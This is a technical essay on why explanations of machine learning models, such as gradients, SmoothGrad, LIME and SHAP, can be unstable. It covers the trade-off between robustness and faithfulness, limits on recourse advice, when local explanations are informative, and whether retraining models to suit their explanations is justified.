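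People affected by a decision often take an explanation as a justification, which gives them another reason to care. A lender with many equally accurate models could choose the one that appears to give race the least weight. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard and cites an analysis of equally accurate models of reoffending, in which criminal history mattered less when race mattered more. Stability across inputs does not protect against this, because explanations of the chosen model could give race the same low score for everyone.

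### What smoothing costs

A user who wants a stable explanation of an erratic model can smooth the explanation. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gives stable explanations without smoothing. For other models, adding a kernel, a rule for averaging over nearby inputs, gives strictly more stable explanations but may make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and their experiments on six explanation methods and four network designs supported the theory.

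A robust model gives stable explanations without extra work only if it is robust in the way the explanation method requires. For gradients, that means low curvature as well as a steady output.

SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies of the input shows where the cost comes from:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + z), where z is random noise with standard deviation σ in each feature

SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a different model, whose output at x is the average of f(x + z) over random noise z, because averaging gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of the average. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a surrogate and the resulting distortion an "explanation gap".

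In the rippling model, the averaging multiplies the gradient's second entry by exp(−(1000σ)² / 2). The table shows the effect on the usual pair of inputs.

| Noise σ | SmoothGrad at (1, 0) | SmoothGrad at (1, 0.00314) | Change between the inputs | Distance from the model's own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.001 | (1, 6.1) | (1, −6.1) | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.002 | (1, 1.4) | (1, −1.4) | 2.7 | 8.6 |
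| 0.01 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 10 |

The more stable the explanation becomes, the further it is from the gradient of the model it is supposed to explain.

Ye and Farnia prove a general limit on this distance:

distance from the original gradient ≤ Λ σ √m

Here m is the number of features and Λ is a limit on the network's curvature, calculated from the size of its weights. This is again curvature times distance, because the noise moves the input by at most σ√m on average.

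The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the error grows with the noise. For a linear model, the error is always zero. But in the experiments on standard image datasets, more smoothing made the maps less faithful to the original gradient and more stable when the network was retrained. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* also finds that more robust saliency maps are less accurate, and links the trade-off to curvature.

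Yeh and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that modest smoothing can make explanations both more stable and more faithful. They measure unfaithfulness, which they call infidelity, by how badly an explanation predicts the effect of a substantial change I in the input:

infidelity = average of [ I · E(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, and the largest measured change between explanations of neighbouring inputs fell from 0.86 to 0.23. The benefit was smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 and stability didn't improve.

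The two results are compatible because they compare the explanation with the model's behaviour over different distances. The gradient is faithful over tiny distances and SmoothGrad over larger ones. If x₂ in the rippling model rises from 0 to 0.0001, the output rises by almost exactly 0.001. The gradient predicts this correctly, while SmoothGrad with noise of 0.01 predicts no change. If x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by only 0.008. The gradient predicts a rise of 10, while SmoothGrad's prediction of no change is nearly right.

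Yeh and colleagues also prove that the infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the original explanations nearby, so smoothing helps when both constants are small. C₁ is small if the model responds to substantial changes in much the same way at neighbouring inputs. C₂ is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations have opposite signs and cancel, as they do across a ripple.

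Near a real switch, smoothing creates errors instead. For a 2.99 kg parcel, SmoothGrad with noise of 0.01 predicts that one more unit of distance adds 0.84 to the price, when it actually adds 1. Smoothing therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness, even on measures that use larger changes. SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity in Kiourti and colleagues' tests.

### Advice that cannot change gradually

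Some people want an explanation because they hope to change the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study attributions that people use as advice about what to change. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach a good enough result, the attribution points towards one:

φ(x) = α (y − x), for some α > 0

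Here y is an input that the person can reach and that gives the result they want. Under mild conditions, there is provably always a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The idea of the proof works even for a simple function like f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

1. If x is below −0.75, only a decrease in x is enough, so the attribution must be negative.
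2. If x is above 0.75, only an increase is enough, so the attribution must be positive.
3. In between, either direction works, so the attribution can have either sign but can't be zero.
4. An attribution that goes continuously from negative to positive has to pass through zero somewhere in between, which step 3 rules out.

The advice therefore has to jump, but this doesn't indicate a flaw in the model or the task, since the function's curvature is only 2 everywhere and the task doesn't change abruptly. SmoothGrad equals 2x for this function, so it avoids the jump. But it is 0 at x = 0, so it gives no advice to someone there who could succeed by moving in either direction.

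Fokkema and colleagues found this problem in an automatic check of profile pictures. The check measures the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. For one rejected picture, the gradient was zero at every pixel, although the user could have fixed it by darkening the background. LIME and SHAP gave flat maps that were no more helpful.

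Two nearly identical people can also get opposite advice that is correct for each of them. Suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and the explanation gives the shortest move out of it. Someone at (0.01, 0) gets the attribution (0.99, 0), while someone at (−0.01, 0) gets (−0.99, 0). The explanations differ by 99 times as much as the inputs, but either person could move in the other's direction and get out after 1.01 instead of 0.99.

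Fokkema and colleagues conclude that useful advice should take priority over stability. They suggest giving people all the directions that would work, or at least several, because a set of options can change more gradually than a single recommendation. Continuous advice is possible if the accepted inputs form a convex region, which is a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each rejected input then has only one nearest accepted input. Few complex models meet this condition.

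The theorem matters only when people use an attribution as advice. SHAP divides credit for a prediction among the features, and a high score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will help.

### What one can conclude from an explanation

Many people use the explanation for one input to guess what the model will do with others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when this is justified. They start with the class of functions the model could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction f(x₀) narrows this class to functions with the same output at x₀, and the explanation narrows it further to those that also have the same explanation there.

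They call the explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict elsewhere. More precisely, one draws a random sample S of n inputs and lists every combination of outputs on S that is still possible. The explanation is informative if

Pr( combinations possible after the explanation ⊊ combinations possible before it ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the explanation has ruled out at least one combination.

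If a user knows that a model f of one feature is linear and that f(2) = 5, the output at 4 could still be anything. Learning that the gradient is 3 fixes it at 11. But if the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at 2 doesn't rule out any combination of outputs at a finite list of other inputs. Any differentiable function with f(2) = 5 can be bent in a tiny region around 2 so that its gradient there is 3, without changing its output at any input on the list.

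Günther and colleagues prove the same for linear functions with tiny wiggles of limited height, which is exactly what the rippling model is. A limit on the size of the gradient doesn't help either, because the gradient could still change over an arbitrarily short distance. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit β on how fast it can change. It then follows that

|f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀) · δ| ≤ β ‖δ‖² / 2

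With β = 2, the gradient predicts the output to within 0.01 for any step of up to 0.1. With β = 10,000, the rippling model's greatest curvature, it guarantees that accuracy only for steps of up to 0.0014. Both gradients count as informative because the definition accepts even a slight narrowing. Günther and colleagues therefore consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

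The result isn't specific to gradients. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if their depth is limited. Any finite number of explanations has the same problem as a single one.

These negative results assume that the user can rule out a function only with certainty. The class of all differentiable functions includes many that ordinary training would almost never produce, so a gradient may still be good evidence in practice. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on probability to future research and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data.

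They also prove that a gradient is informative if the user knows it is stable around the input, even if the model is unrestricted elsewhere. An unstable gradient can be perfectly faithful at one input but shouldn't be applied to a nearby one. For a user who wants to apply it there, the instability is a failure whatever its cause, unless they know where the explanation stops applying.

### Changing the model to suit the explanation

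Researchers sometimes respond to unstable explanations by training a new model. Bove and colleagues find this paradoxical, because explanation methods are meant to provide insight into the model. They cite, for example, a proposal to train models so that LIME and SHAP disagree less. They would rather have developers consider the model, the explanation method and the users' needs together from the start.

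The objection is strongest when the model has already been used to make decisions. Someone who was refused a loan last month needs an explanation of the model used in that decision, and explaining a smoother model trained since then doesn't provide one.

The best reply is that a smoother model may also be a better one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, moderate weight decay made explanations more stable and the network slightly more accurate. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta give another reason in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. Robust networks have smoother boundaries between classes, so the gradient at an input is closer to perpendicular to the boundary. Attributions therefore show more accurately what would change the classification.

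But a smoother model can also be much less accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on a small set of photographs called ImageNette. Adding noise to the images changed the adversarially trained models' explanations less. But on all three datasets, these explanations were less stable as measured by relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's raw scores. This may be partly because adversarial training steadies the raw scores, so the same change in an explanation counts for more.

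Bhusal and colleagues then added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. This improved relative output stability, though it remained slightly worse than for the ordinary networks. In a study with 65 participants, people found the resulting saliency maps more sufficient and trustworthy. On ImageNette, however, the network with the blurring layer misclassified 33% of the images, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. Explanations like these could therefore easily lead people to put more trust in a less accurate model.

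Retraining is easy to defend when the new model is at least as accurate as the old one, including near the inputs in question. If accuracy falls, the developer is trading better predictions for more stable explanations, and few users would choose that if they knew about it.

### What each cause calls for

If the explanation method causes the disagreement, the analyst should not change the model. Random noise in LIME and KernelSHAP typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Bove and colleagues also mention methods that replace the random sampling with a fixed procedure. Systematic errors, such as a jump at the edge of one of LIME's bins or credit that SHAP assigns based on the model's behavior on the other side of a switch, require a different method because more samples won't correct them.

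If the model is erratic where the task is simple, the remedy is to make the model more robust, and moderate weight decay is a sensible place to start. If nobody can change the model, a smoothed explanation can still describe the model's broader behaviour, as long as the user knows how wide a neighbourhood of inputs it covers. A developer looking for faults should see the unsmoothed explanation too.

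When the cause remains unclear, the analyst can report how much the explanation varies. Bove and colleagues cite several proposals to present this variation to users as a kind of uncertainty. That is reasonable when the variation is noise from the explanation method, but misleading for the courier's parcels, because the explanation changes at 3 kg even though the price is certain.

If the task itself changes, there is nothing to repair. The user needs to know that the relevant features change here, and smoothing either the model or the explanation would hide that. For a 2.99 kg parcel, adding one sentence to the attribution would be enough: "From 3 kg, the price depends on volume instead of distance."
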